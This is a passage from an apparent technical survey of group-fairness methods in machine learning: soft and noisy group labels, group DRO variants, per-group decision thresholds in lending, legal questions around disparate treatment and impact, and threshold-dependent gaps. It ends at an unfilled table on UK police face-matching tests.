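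According to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), the most accurate classifier that meets a fairness condition shifts each person's decision threshold by an amount that depends on that person's group membership probabilities. Rounding these probabilities to 0 or 1 therefore discards information that, in theory, the best classifier uses.

### Scaling each loss by a membership probability

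Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, put fractional losses into group DRO and called the result PG-DRO. As in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, a group is a correct label plus an attribute. The label is on record, so only the attribute is uncertain. A landbird with a 70% chance of a water background counts 0.7 in "landbird on water", 0.3 in "landbird on land" and 0 in both waterbird groups. The method has four steps:

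1. Train a classifier to predict the attribute from a small set of examples with recorded groups.
2. Use it to estimate the attribute probabilities of every training example.
3. Compute each group's fractional loss, and add Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for small groups, $C/\sqrt{\tilde n_j}$, with the group's total weight $\tilde n_j$ in place of its size.
4. Train on the group with the highest result.

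The first step can also use CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text descriptions. For example, it compares a photograph with the words "male" and "female" and converts the two similarities into probabilities. This requires no group labels.

Ghosal and Li tested PG-DRO on the bird photographs, the CelebA hair colour task, the MultiNLI sentence pairs and a set of online comments. PG-DRO used recorded group labels only for the validation set, while group DRO also used them for all the training data.

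| Worst-group test accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO | PG-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.2% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Hair colour | 47.2% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Online comments | 58.4% | 69.1% | 73.6% |

Only the lead on the comments is clearly larger than the variation between runs, which was mostly around one point.

Ghosal and Li tested soft membership more directly by giving both methods the same estimated group probabilities and rounding them for group DRO. They did this with five ways of estimating the groups. Keeping the probabilities raised worst-group accuracy by 1.7 to 3.0 points on the birds and by 0 to 1.9 points on hair colour. The benefit is consistent but small, and most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from having any estimate of the groups.

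### Guarding against the worst possible weights

PG-DRO treats the estimated probabilities as correct. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) requires the model to meet the fairness condition under every set of weights that fits the evidence.

The method starts with two datasets. The main one has features, outcomes and an unreliable group label for everyone. A much smaller one has both the unreliable label and the true group, and need not contain features or outcomes. This smaller dataset shows how often people with each label belong to each true group.

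Suppose a lender approves 90 of 100 applicants labelled A and 40 of 100 labelled B, and the small dataset shows that 80% of each label is correct. Group B has 100 true members, 80 labelled B and 20 labelled A, but nobody knows which applicants they are. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the decisions, the approval rate in group B is $0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 50\%$. In the worst case, group B includes everyone the lender refused, which is 60 people labelled B and 10 labelled A. Only the other 30 members were approved, so the rate is 30%.

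In terms of weights, each refused applicant counts fully in B. Each approved applicant counts 0.5 if labelled B and 0.11 if labelled A. In general, the weights may depend on a person's decision, outcome and unreliable label, but their average for each label must match the small dataset. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* uses the same set of weights to put bounds on a measured gap. Training repeats three steps:

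1. Solve a linear program for the weights that make the current model's violations largest.
2. Hold those weights fixed and take a gradient step on the loss plus the penalties, with the hinge in place of the hard decision.
3. Raise the multiplier of each violated constraint, and lower the others.

Wang and colleagues proved that a more elaborate version converges, but it needs an idealised optimiser and returns a mixture of models.

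Their other method requires only the share of each group's members who are mislabelled. If that share is at most $\gamma$ and the errors don't change the group sizes, the selection rates in the true and labelled groups differ by at most $\gamma$. The model must therefore meet the condition for every possible group within that distance of the labelled one. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) also assumes only that the error rates are known, and uses them to assess a model across overlapping groups.

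In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.2, so the method guards against an approval rate of $40\% - 20\% = 20\%$ in B. That rate is impossible because it would require 20 refused applicants among those labelled A, and there are only 10.

The bound is also too conservative when people with wrong labels resemble those with correct ones. The actual error in the approval rate is the share of wrong labels times the difference in approval rates between the members the label misses and the outsiders it includes. If 20% of labels are wrong and that difference is 10 points, the rate is off by 2 points, but the method allows for an error of 20 points.

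Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on Adult, with three racial groups, and on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, with three education groups. On Adult, each group's true positive rate could be at most 5 points below the overall rate. On the credit data, the limit was 3 points and also covered false positive rates. They moved between 10% and 50% of people to a random wrong group. The table gives the error rates of the resulting models:

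| Wrong labels | Adult, distance bound | Adult, soft weights | Credit, distance bound | Credit, soft weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 20.6% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 15.7% | 20.9% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 20.9% | 18.8% | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 21.1% |

Constrained training with the true groups had error rates of 14.6% on Adult and 18.0% on the credit data. A model that always predicts "no" would have error rates of about 24% and 22%, because those are the shares of high earners and defaulters. With 20% wrong labels, the distance bound therefore removed more than half of the model's advantage over that trivial rule on both datasets. Soft weights raised the error rate far less up to that point, but with 50% wrong labels they did no better.

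Both methods met the limits for the true groups on average, except for overshoots of at most 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Training on the wrong labels as if they were correct kept the error rate low, but the violations for the true groups grew as the labels got worse.

### When most people have no group label

Some datasets have reliable group labels for a few people and none for the rest. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) proposed Worst-off DRO for this case in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*. People with a recorded group stay in it, and everyone else gets the soft membership that maximises the weighted group loss, subject to a limit on how far each group's total share can move from its known or estimated share.

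Suppose none of the three applicants from the start of this section has a recorded group. The groups make up 60% and 40% of the population, so they have room for 1.8 and 1.2 applicants. The first group currently has the higher weight relative to its size, so a loss counts for more there. The applicant with a loss of 1.4 goes entirely into the first group, and the one with a loss of 0.2 goes entirely into the second. The applicant with a loss of 0.5 is split, with 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. The group losses are then 1.0 and 0.25. Without the limits on size, all three applicants would go into the first group, and its loss would be their average, 0.7.

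If the true memberships satisfy the limits, the loss that the method minimises is an upper bound on the group DRO loss with the true groups. This guarantee requires good estimates of the group shares. Lokhande and colleagues assume that group labels are missing completely at random, which is false if, for example, applicants who expect discrimination are more likely to withhold their race.

Sampling error also means that a tolerance that works well may exclude the true memberships. The bird data had 508 group labels, so an estimate of the largest group's share, 73%, has a standard error of about 2 points. Yet performance on the birds got worse when the tolerance was wider than about 1 point.

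The experiments used group labels for about 10% of the training data. The table gives accuracy on the minority group:

| Method | Birds | Coloured digits | Adult | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60% | 13% | 68% | 45% |
| Group DRO on labelled examples only | 44% | 36% | 67% | 40% |
| Worst-off DRO | 65% | 39% | 71% | 49% |
| Group DRO with all groups known | 83% | 50% | 82% | 80% |

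Worst-off DRO beat ordinary training on all four datasets but stayed 11 to 31 points below group DRO with complete labels. PG-DRO did much better on the birds, reaching 89.2% with group labels for 5% of the validation set, or about 60 photographs. The two experiments differ in other ways, since even group DRO with complete labels reached only 83% in the Worst-off DRO experiment. Still, a large difference is plausible, because PG-DRO uses the photograph to estimate whether the background is water, while Worst-off DRO uses only the loss. Lokhande and colleagues deliberately avoided guessing people's groups, since a guess could expose something a person chose to keep private.

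### Errors in the membership weights

Badly calibrated probabilities can make soft groups worse than hard ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people belong to B and the rest to A, and a classifier gives each member of B a 90% chance of belonging to B and each member of A a 10% chance. A membership threshold of 0.5 would sort everybody correctly. But the soft version of B has a total weight of $45 + 95 = 140$ people, and about two thirds of that weight comes from members of A. If the average loss is 1.0 in B and 0.3 in A, the soft loss of B is only 0.53.

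The evidence for this failure is indirect. The CFPB's test showed that real membership probabilities can be badly calibrated. Ghosal and Li checked how often the most likely group was correct, not whether the probabilities were calibrated. They also trained their classifier on examples reweighted by how common they were, so its probabilities may not match the training data, where 95% of landbirds are on land. Neither study measured how much bad calibration harms a trained model.

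Weights can also mislead if the loss differs between members and non-members with the same probability of membership. Suppose everyone in a town has a 30% chance of belonging to B, and the average loss is 1.0 in B and 0.3 in A. The soft groups both have a loss of 0.51, so group DRO does not correct the gap. The mortgage data showed this kind of bias in measured gaps, but only the argument above supports the claim that it also misdirects training. Wang and colleagues' soft weights allow for a link between labelling errors and outcomes, but their experiments used random errors and so did not test this.

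When group labels are estimated, a small group can easily gain many wrong members, because even a low error rate in a large group mislabels many examples. In one of Ghosal and Li's tests, the estimated labels were correct for 95.1% of the 184 landbirds on water and 83.7% of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The estimated "landbird on water" group therefore contained about 175 correct photographs and 570 wrong ones. Even so, worst-group accuracy was 87.1% with these hard labels and 89.2% with probabilities, compared with 90.7% for group DRO with the true groups.

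Missing real group members seems to do more damage than including outsiders. Delzer and Bender found that their automated tool's labels were as little as 20% accurate for minority groups, and that methods usually corrected the model less with these labels than with true ones. This evidence is for hard labels, and none of these studies measured blurring separately for soft labels.

### Finding groups from a model's mistakes

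Several recent methods infer groups from a model's errors, without group labels. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) train a model and split each class into an "easy" branch, for examples it classifies correctly, and a "hard" branch for the rest. They then train a separate output for each branch and can repeat the split. The idea is that a network first learns a shortcut, such as judging birds by their background, so its mistakes are mostly minority cases.

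The hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men. In skin lesion images, the hard branch captured only 47% of the benign lesions without the coloured patch that serves as a shortcut. The method's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on the birds and 86.1% on hair colour, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ordinary training. On a digit task where ordinary training already reached 93.9%, the method reached 93.7%.

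Garg and colleagues calculated what share of the mistakes comes from the minority. If 95% of the data fit the shortcut and the model departs from it 2% of the time, the minority accounts for 72% of the mistakes. By the same formula, the share falls to 32% if the model departs from the shortcut 10% of the time. They acknowledge that the method fails if minority cases are easy to learn, and that a large majority can outnumber the real minority in a hard branch.

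*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags examples by how sensitive a trained model is to changes in the image. It flagged about twice as many photographs as the true minority groups contain, but retraining with the flags raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Accuracy on the majority groups fell by one to two points. The paper argues that the extra photographs do little harm because upweighting an example the model already classifies correctly has little effect. The result comes from a single run on one dataset.

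### When the hardest cases are errors in the data

That argument fails if the recorded outcomes of the extra cases are wrong. A model that has learned the task well has a high loss on a mislabelled example, so Worst-off DRO would tend to put the example in the worst-off group, and a method that searches for mistakes would flag it. Lokhande and colleagues did not test this by varying the number of wrong outcomes, but there is direct evidence for similar methods.

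*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) studied a method that retrains on the examples a first model got wrong. As the share of wrong labels rose, the first model still found the true minority cases, but mislabelled majority cases increasingly outnumbered them among the selected examples. A loss function designed to resist wrong labels did not help, because when a model correctly classifies a mislabelled example, the method counts the prediction as an error and selects the example.

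Label errors can outnumber the real members of a small group. If 10% of the bird labels are wrong, about 350 landbirds on land are labelled "waterbirds on land". That group has only 56 real members, about 50 of which keep their label, so seven of every eight photographs in it would be mislabelled.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures worst-group accuracy after randomly flipping labels in the bird data. AFR gives more weight to high-loss examples when it retrains a network's last layer. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing similar examples. POTER is Jo and colleagues' own method.

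| Wrong labels | Group DRO | AFR | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 90.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 58.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

POTER chooses weights without using the loss. It builds a reference set from validation examples, mostly or entirely from the minority groups, and finds the smallest total change that would transform the training data into that set, one class at a time. Examples that need large changes to match the set get low weights. A landbird on land mislabelled as "waterbird" looks unlike the real waterbirds on land in the reference set, so it gets a low weight. Weights also vary within a group. For example, a waterbird whose background mixes land and water gets a higher weight than one on open water.

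Wrong labels may also be concentrated in the minority, for example when doctors underdiagnose one group. When 60% of the minority labels were wrong, worst-group accuracy on the bird dataset was 7.5% for KNN-RAD and 78.3% for POTER.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also avoids the problem by using a small set with recorded groups to choose the weights. It gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. Techniques for training on noisy labels are less reliable for small groups. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested them on images where the minority was 30% of the data. Calibration for the majority stayed good when fewer than about 25% of labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority got worse even at low error rates.

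Both reweighting methods depend on the quality of the small trusted set. POTER needs the set to have correct outcomes and examples that represent the groups well. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens if the set has no examples from a group.

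## Setting a separate decision threshold for each group after training

The training methods so far all change what the model learns, but post-processing changes only the decision thresholds. A lender can therefore use it to correct a model that it bought from a vendor and cannot retrain. Hardt and colleagues developed the standard version, which requires the score, group and recorded outcome for each person in a sample. The zero gradient is not a problem here, because a computer can count the decisions at every possible threshold and pick the best one.

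### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 applicants who would repay and 100 who would not. A model sorts the applicants into three score bands.

| Score band | A, would repay | A, would not | B, would repay | B, would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Middle | 25 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Low | 15 | 60 | 40 | 55 |

With the same threshold for everybody, the lender makes the most correct decisions by approving only the high band, which gives a true positive rate of 60% in A and 30% in B. To reach equal opportunity, it keeps A's threshold and lowers B's so that B's middle band also qualifies. This raises B's true positive rate to 60%, but it also raises B's false positive rate from 10% to 45%.

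Equalised odds requires both rates to match. No pair of thresholds achieves this unless the lender approves everybody or nobody, so any other solution has to include some random approvals. The most accurate one keeps B's original threshold and approves 46% of A's high band and 6% of everyone else in A, chosen at random. The true positive rate in A is then $0.46 \times 60 + 0.06 \times 40 = 30\%$ and the false positive rate is $0.46 \times 10 + 0.06 \times 90 = 10\%$, the same as in B.

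| Rule | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Selection rate, A and B | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 60%, 30% | 10%, 10% | 35%, 20% | 67.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 60%, 60% | 10%, 45% | 35%, 52.5% | 66.3% |
| Equalised odds | 30%, 30% | 10%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 60.0% |

Equalised odds levels down here, because it halves the number of repayers in A who get a loan and nobody in B gains.

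### When the lender needs a lottery

As with the mixtures of models described earlier, a lottery can help when many people share a score. To reach demographic parity in the example without changing any decisions in A, the lender would have to approve all 40 people in B's high band and draw 30 of the 65 in its middle band by lot. Hardt and colleagues show that one fixed threshold per group is always enough for equal opportunity if the scores vary smoothly.

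Equalised odds usually still requires a lottery when the score is finer. As the threshold falls, a group's true and false positive rates both rise, and plotting one against the other gives the ROC curve. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point on this plot. If the model predicts better for A than for B, A's curve lies above B's and the two usually meet only at the corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. A lottery lets the lender move A to a point below its curve, so that decisions for A are as inaccurate as those for B.

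Accepting a small gap between groups can make randomisation unnecessary. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any tolerated gap. In one of its examples, allowing a difference of 5 percentage points in each rate was enough to avoid randomisation.

Some software randomises between thresholds without making this obvious. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, got different results from identical runs of ThresholdOptimizer, Fairlearn's post-processing tool, because it was switching between thresholds at random. The results became repeatable only after Narla fixed the random seed at the prediction step.

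### What it costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of the people at a given score do not default. The table shows the lender's profit as a share of the maximum. The lender earns the maximum by using the most profitable threshold for each group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
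|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With the same threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify. The costs are probably larger than a real lender's would be, because Hardt and colleagues counted a missed payment on any account as a default, which is far more common than a default on a single new loan. They chose this definition to show the differences between the criteria more clearly.

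They also see an advantage in making the lender bear the cost of poor predictions. A lender using a common threshold has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, but under equal opportunity poor predictions for that group cost it money, so it has a reason to collect better data. They advise using post-processing only when it is no longer possible to get better features and more data.

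### Thresholds against training-time methods

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models to test many researchers' assumption that setting thresholds after training is too simple to match building fairness into training. Hardt also helped develop the thresholding method. They used six datasets, five from the US census and one on medical spending. In the main experiments, they combined four kinds of model with five fairness methods, including FairGBM and the reductions method, and tried 50 random settings of each combination.

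Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing because researchers required it to equalise the error rates exactly, while the competing methods left a small gap and kept more accuracy. The competing methods also often started from a better model. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" every model, choosing the thresholds that maximise accuracy with no fairness condition. This shows how good the underlying scores are. They then took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and computed its best thresholds for every permitted gap in error rates.

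On every dataset, this one model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within statistical uncertainty. On three of the five census tasks, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. The method evidently improved the scores, since the model was still the most accurate after Cruz and Hardt removed its fairness adjustment. Training with the reductions method took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model, while post-processing added little time.

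The study covers only tabular data and equalised odds. Its post-processing thresholds also depend on each person's group when the decision is made, which gives post-processing an advantage over the reductions method. Some lenders cannot use group membership this way.

One argument for training-time methods is that a model's score can leave out information that post-processing needs. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Suppose half of all applicants repay. An applicant's group matches the outcome 95% of the time, and one other feature, such as payment history, matches it 90% of the time. A model that minimises errors uses only the group, so it approves everybody in one group and nobody in the other. Post-processing uses only the decision and the group, which are now identical, so it cannot distinguish between members of the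 same group. To satisfy equalised odds, it has to fall to 50% accuracy, no better than a coin flip. A rule that uses only payment history also satisfies equalised odds and is 90% accurate.

The failure disappears if the model produces good probabilities from both features:

| | Good payment history | Bad payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Group that usually repays | 99% | 68% |
| Group that usually does not | 32% | 1% |

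With a threshold of 80% in the first group and 20% in the second, the lender approves exactly the people with a good payment history. Post-processing thus recovers the 90% rule. Hardt and colleagues had already proved more generally that if the scores are close to the true probabilities, the post-processed decisions are close to the best any method can achieve under the same criterion.

Woodworth and colleagues reply that nobody learns the true probabilities from limited data, and that the problem returns when the model may use only a few features, as could happen with a lender's very short scorecard. They recommend constraining the model during training and then correcting the remaining gap on separate data. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of the problem in their datasets, perhaps because the best models there, all based on boosted decision trees, produce scores close to the true probabilities.

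Separate thresholds cannot change the order in which the model ranks people within a group, so how much they help depends on the scores. In the worked example, no threshold gives B more than 60% correct decisions, because the model ranks B's applicants poorly, and only a better model could help them. Training-time balancing can produce a better model, as group DRO did on the bird photographs, but it often fails to. Speech recognition has no threshold to adjust. For yes-or-no decisions based on tabular data, the evidence favours training the most accurate model available and then setting a threshold for each group.

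### Fitting the thresholds badly

Narla ran ThresholdOptimizer on eight prediction tasks, from bar exams to farm loans, with up to three models each. Two of the tasks used the same data. With demographic parity as the goal, the tool narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. The three increases were at most 2.2 points, but the tool also changed how many people the models flagged. One farm loan model had predicted default for about 2% of borrowers. After the correction, it predicted default for 16% to 19% of every type of business, although only 5% defaulted. On consumer loans, another model's predicted default rate rose from under 4% to about 40%, twice the true rate. Narla did not separate the effect of the fairness condition from that of the tool's accuracy target, which gave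 defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight however rare defaults were. Narla advises measuring the gap before applying the tool, because correcting a model that is already nearly equal can create a disparity.

The five failures with large gaps had two causes, one of which was tiny groups. Narla measured the gap between the most and least selected groups, and the test data on criminal defendants included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. For one model, the gap rose from 54.5 points to 71.4, but without groups of fewer than 30 people it fell from 38.5 points to 18.7.

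The other cause was choosing thresholds on the model's training data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, fits its training data almost perfectly, so its scores on that data are very different from its scores for new people. In a set of 395 school students, thresholds chosen this way widened the gap between boys and girls from 23.5 points to 36.3, while thresholds chosen on data that Narla had held back reduced it to 0.7. For simpler models, holding data back gave smaller improvements than using all of it.

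### Group thresholds hidden inside a trained model

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) considers every way of turning an applicant's features into a decision. It proves that the rules that give the lender the most profit for each size of gap all apply a fixed threshold in each group to the true probability of repayment. A lender might prefer a training-time method because its final model has no visible group thresholds, but the best possible rules still have them.

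Suppose a lender refuses someone with an 80% chance of repaying and approves a member of the same group with a 60% chance. Swapping the two decisions raises expected profit without changing the group's selection rate. The lender can keep swapping until it has approved the group's members most likely to repay, which is the same as setting a threshold. The proof extends this argument from selection rates to other measures and to partial fairness, but only for one measure at a time, so it does not cover equalised odds.

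An actual method may fall short of the ideal the theorem describes. Wilms and Heitz checked one method, which trains a classifier on the Adult census data without access to the protected attribute. They grouped people by estimated probability and counted how many the classifier selected. When it ignored fairness, its cutoff was the same for both groups. When it reduced the gap to 5 points, its cutoff moved down for one group and up for the other, because other features revealed enough about the protected attribute. The cutoffs were not sharp, and the method was less accurate than explicit thresholds.

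This is one example on one dataset, and Wilms and Heitz call it anecdotal. But it fits the earlier result for the linear surrogate, where the best solution also amounted to a 60% cutoff for one group and 40% for the other.

### When equal precision means choosing the worst

In lending, precision is the share of approved applicants who repay. Judges, police forces and advertisers often care about precision too. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, found that requiring equal precision across groups can make a lender refuse a group's best applicants.

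Suppose a lender has five applicants from a small group, whose chances of repaying are 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%. Approving all five gives an expected precision of 60%, and approving from the top down always gives at least that. If precision in the much larger group is 52.5%, the lender can match it while approving as many of the five as possible only by refusing the person most likely to repay and approving the other four. It could instead raise precision in the large group, but that would mean refusing many profitable customers.

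Baumann and colleagues proved that when the common precision is below a group's overall repayment rate, the most profitable rule with equal precision approves the members of that group whose predicted chance of repaying is below a threshold. In their simulation, a lender gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. The larger group has a repayment rate of 39%, and the smaller one, a tenth of its size, has a rate of 60%. The best rule with equal precision approves people in the larger group whose predicted chance of repaying is above 37%, and people in the smaller group whose chance is *below* 84%.

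When the groups were the same size, the lender approved the applicants most likely to repay in each group, but with a threshold of 44% for the group that repays less often and 8% for the other. Requiring equal precision, which was meant to protect the disadvantaged group, made loans harder for it to get. The same thing happened with data on criminal defendants, for a decision-maker who considers a missed reoffender ten times worse than a needless detention. Without a fairness condition, the best rule detained everyone with a risk above 15%. With equal precision, it detained non-white defendants above 5% and white defendants above 27%.

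*Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) shows that ordinary optimisation can produce this kind of selection, which people usually call "cherry-picking" and blame on bad intent. By the paper's definition, a model cherry-picks if it can approve one person and refuse a member of the same group who is more likely to succeed. The lottery for equalised odds in the worked example does this, since it refuses 54% of A's high band while approving a few people from the low band. Demographic parity and equal opportunity do not force a profit-maximising lender to cherry-pick.

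The risk also depends on how a decision affects people. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, a treatment helps the sick and harms the healthy, and fairness means that both groups benefit equally on average. Most of the best rules selected people in one group starting with the lowest scores.

### The law on group thresholds

A lender without group records can set group thresholds only on estimated membership, and its decisions then inherit the errors of the estimate.

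Using group membership to make decisions brings a legal risk. US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more, even without proof of intent. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) notes that fairness researchers often equate disparate treatment with any use of a protected attribute, which simplifies the legal concept. By that reading, group thresholds are disparate treatment. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that many people hesitate to use fairness constraints because they believe the ban on race-based classification rules them out. Drawing on the legal scholar Hellman, it argues that the two categories are less rigid than people assume. A lender that sets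 thresholds by race would be relying on that argument.

Disparate impact law, by contrast, gives organisations a reason to close gaps. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that courts generally follow three steps in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The plaintiff first shows that a neutral practice affects a protected group differently. The employer may then answer that the practice serves a business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose.

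The US employment regulator's four-fifths guideline treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Narla points out that the credit discrimination act does not adopt this rule, although researchers apply it widely. In the worked example, B's selection rate under a single threshold is 57% of A's, which would fail the rule. Under equal opportunity, A's rate is 67% of B's, which would also fail.

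The third step is harder to apply to a model. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), the central question is how closely an alternative must match the original's performance. Wilms and Heitz offer their best possible rules as a benchmark because they show how far the gap could shrink at the same profit. But the benchmark sets a separate threshold for each group, so a plaintiff who relies on it could be proposing an alternative that the employer may not lawfully use.

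In 2026 US agencies moved to weaken disparate impact liability in lending and housing. The CFPB amended its credit rules in April 2026 to exclude practices that are discriminatory only in effect. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes a proposal by the housing department to rescind the disparate impact liability that a 2013 rule wrote into enforcement of the Fair Housing Act. It adds that courts' interpretation of disparate treatment has stayed fairly consistent. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to close a gap between groups than they had a few years ago, but about as much legal reason not to use explicit group thresholds to close it.

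Methods that hide the thresholds make the legal position harder to judge. Wilms and Heitz frame the problem in terms of direct and indirect discrimination, which correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. They ask, but do not answer, whether a model that makes nearly the same decisions without taking the group as an input should count as discriminatory if explicit group thresholds do.

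## How changing the decision threshold brings a gap back

Separate thresholds for each group and training methods that count decisions equalise a rate only at the thresholds in use at the time. Organisations often move their thresholds later. A lender may want to approve fewer people in a recession, and a police force may want more leads. Moving the threshold can bring the gap back even if the model and the people it scores stay the same.

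### Why the gap depends on the threshold

The eight applicants from the first section have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3 in group A and −1, −1, −1 and 3 in group B.

| Decision threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 100% | −25 points |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | +50 points |
| 2 | 0% | 25% | −25 points |

An auditor would conclude that the lender favours A if they checked it at a threshold of 0, but B if they checked it at 2 or −2.

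Let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the shares of groups A and B with a score of $t$ or less. The selection rate in A is $1 - F_A(t)$, and the gap between A and B is $F_B(t) - F_A(t)$. The gap is zero at every threshold only if the two groups have the same score distribution. If the rates are equal at one threshold, $F_A$ and $F_B$ are equal there but may differ at other thresholds.

Equal mean scores don't guarantee equal rates either, because the difference in mean scores is the gap added up over all thresholds:

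$$\bar s_A - \bar s_B = \int \big(F_B(t) - F_A(t)\big)\, dt.$$

In the example, the gap is −25 points between −3 and −1, +50 points between −1 and 1, and −25 points between 1 and 3. Each interval is 2 wide, so the gap integrates to $-0.5 + 1 - 0.5 = 0$, which is why the linear surrogate misses it completely.

Balancing the log loss has a similar weakness. For an applicant who repaid and has a predicted probability of $p$,

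$$-\log p = \int_p^1 \frac{1}{t}\, dt.$$

The integral covers every threshold above $p$, where the lender would wrongly refuse this person. Log loss therefore adds up the mistakes at all thresholds, with a weight of $1/t$ for refused repayers and $1/(1-t)$ for approved defaulters. Two groups can have the same total log loss but very different mistakes at a given threshold.

An earlier section gave an example of two groups, A and B, each with a log loss of 0.325. In A, the model gives nine of ten people a probability of 0.9 for their true outcome and gives the tenth 0.1. In B, it gives all ten 0.7225. Suppose all twenty people repaid.

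| Decision threshold | Repayers refused in A | Repayers refused in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

At thresholds between 0.1 and 0.7225, the refusal rate is 10 points higher in group A. Between 0.7225 and 0.9, it is 90 points higher in group B. The 10-point gap covers a much wider range of thresholds, so each gap adds 0.198 to the loss of the group it disadvantages, and the two cancel. A lender that balanced the losses and then raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would go from a 10-point gap against A to a 90-point gap against B.

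Training with a steep sigmoid equalises the rates at one threshold and does little elsewhere, because almost all of its gradient comes from people near that threshold. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people. In A, 40 have a predicted probability of 0.9, 20 have 0.55 and 40 have 0.2. In B, 20 have 0.9, 20 have 0.45 and 60 have 0.2. A penalty centred on 0.5 pushes the 20 people at 0.55 just below 0.5 and the 20 people at 0.45 just above it. Each group then has 40 people above 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.6, A still has 40 people above it and B has 20.

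| Decision threshold | Gap before the penalty | Gap after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 40 points | 0 |
| 0.7 | 20 points | 20 points |

### The test of the UK police's face-matching software

The clearest public evidence of a threshold effect in a deployed system comes from the Police National Database, which UK police use to identify unknown people. An officer submits an image, often a still from a security camera. The software compares it with custody photographs, scores each one for how similar the faces are, and returns the best matches above a decision threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million of these photographs, and forces run about 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator and then an investigating officer compare the faces by eye, and police are supposed to treat a match as a lead, not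 as evidence.

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software, which Cognitec makes. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used images of 401 volunteers who were actors, extras and police cadets aged 12 to 76. The volunteers' images were mostly of good quality and included selfies and snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The laboratory searched for the volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups.

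In 3,513 searches, the database contained a photograph of the volunteer. The correct-match rate is the share of these that returned that photograph as one of the top two results. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any match the software returned was wrong. The false-match rate is the share of these that returned a match.

| Decision threshold | Correct: Asian | Correct: Black | Correct: white | False: Asian | False: Black | False: white | False: Black women |
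|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
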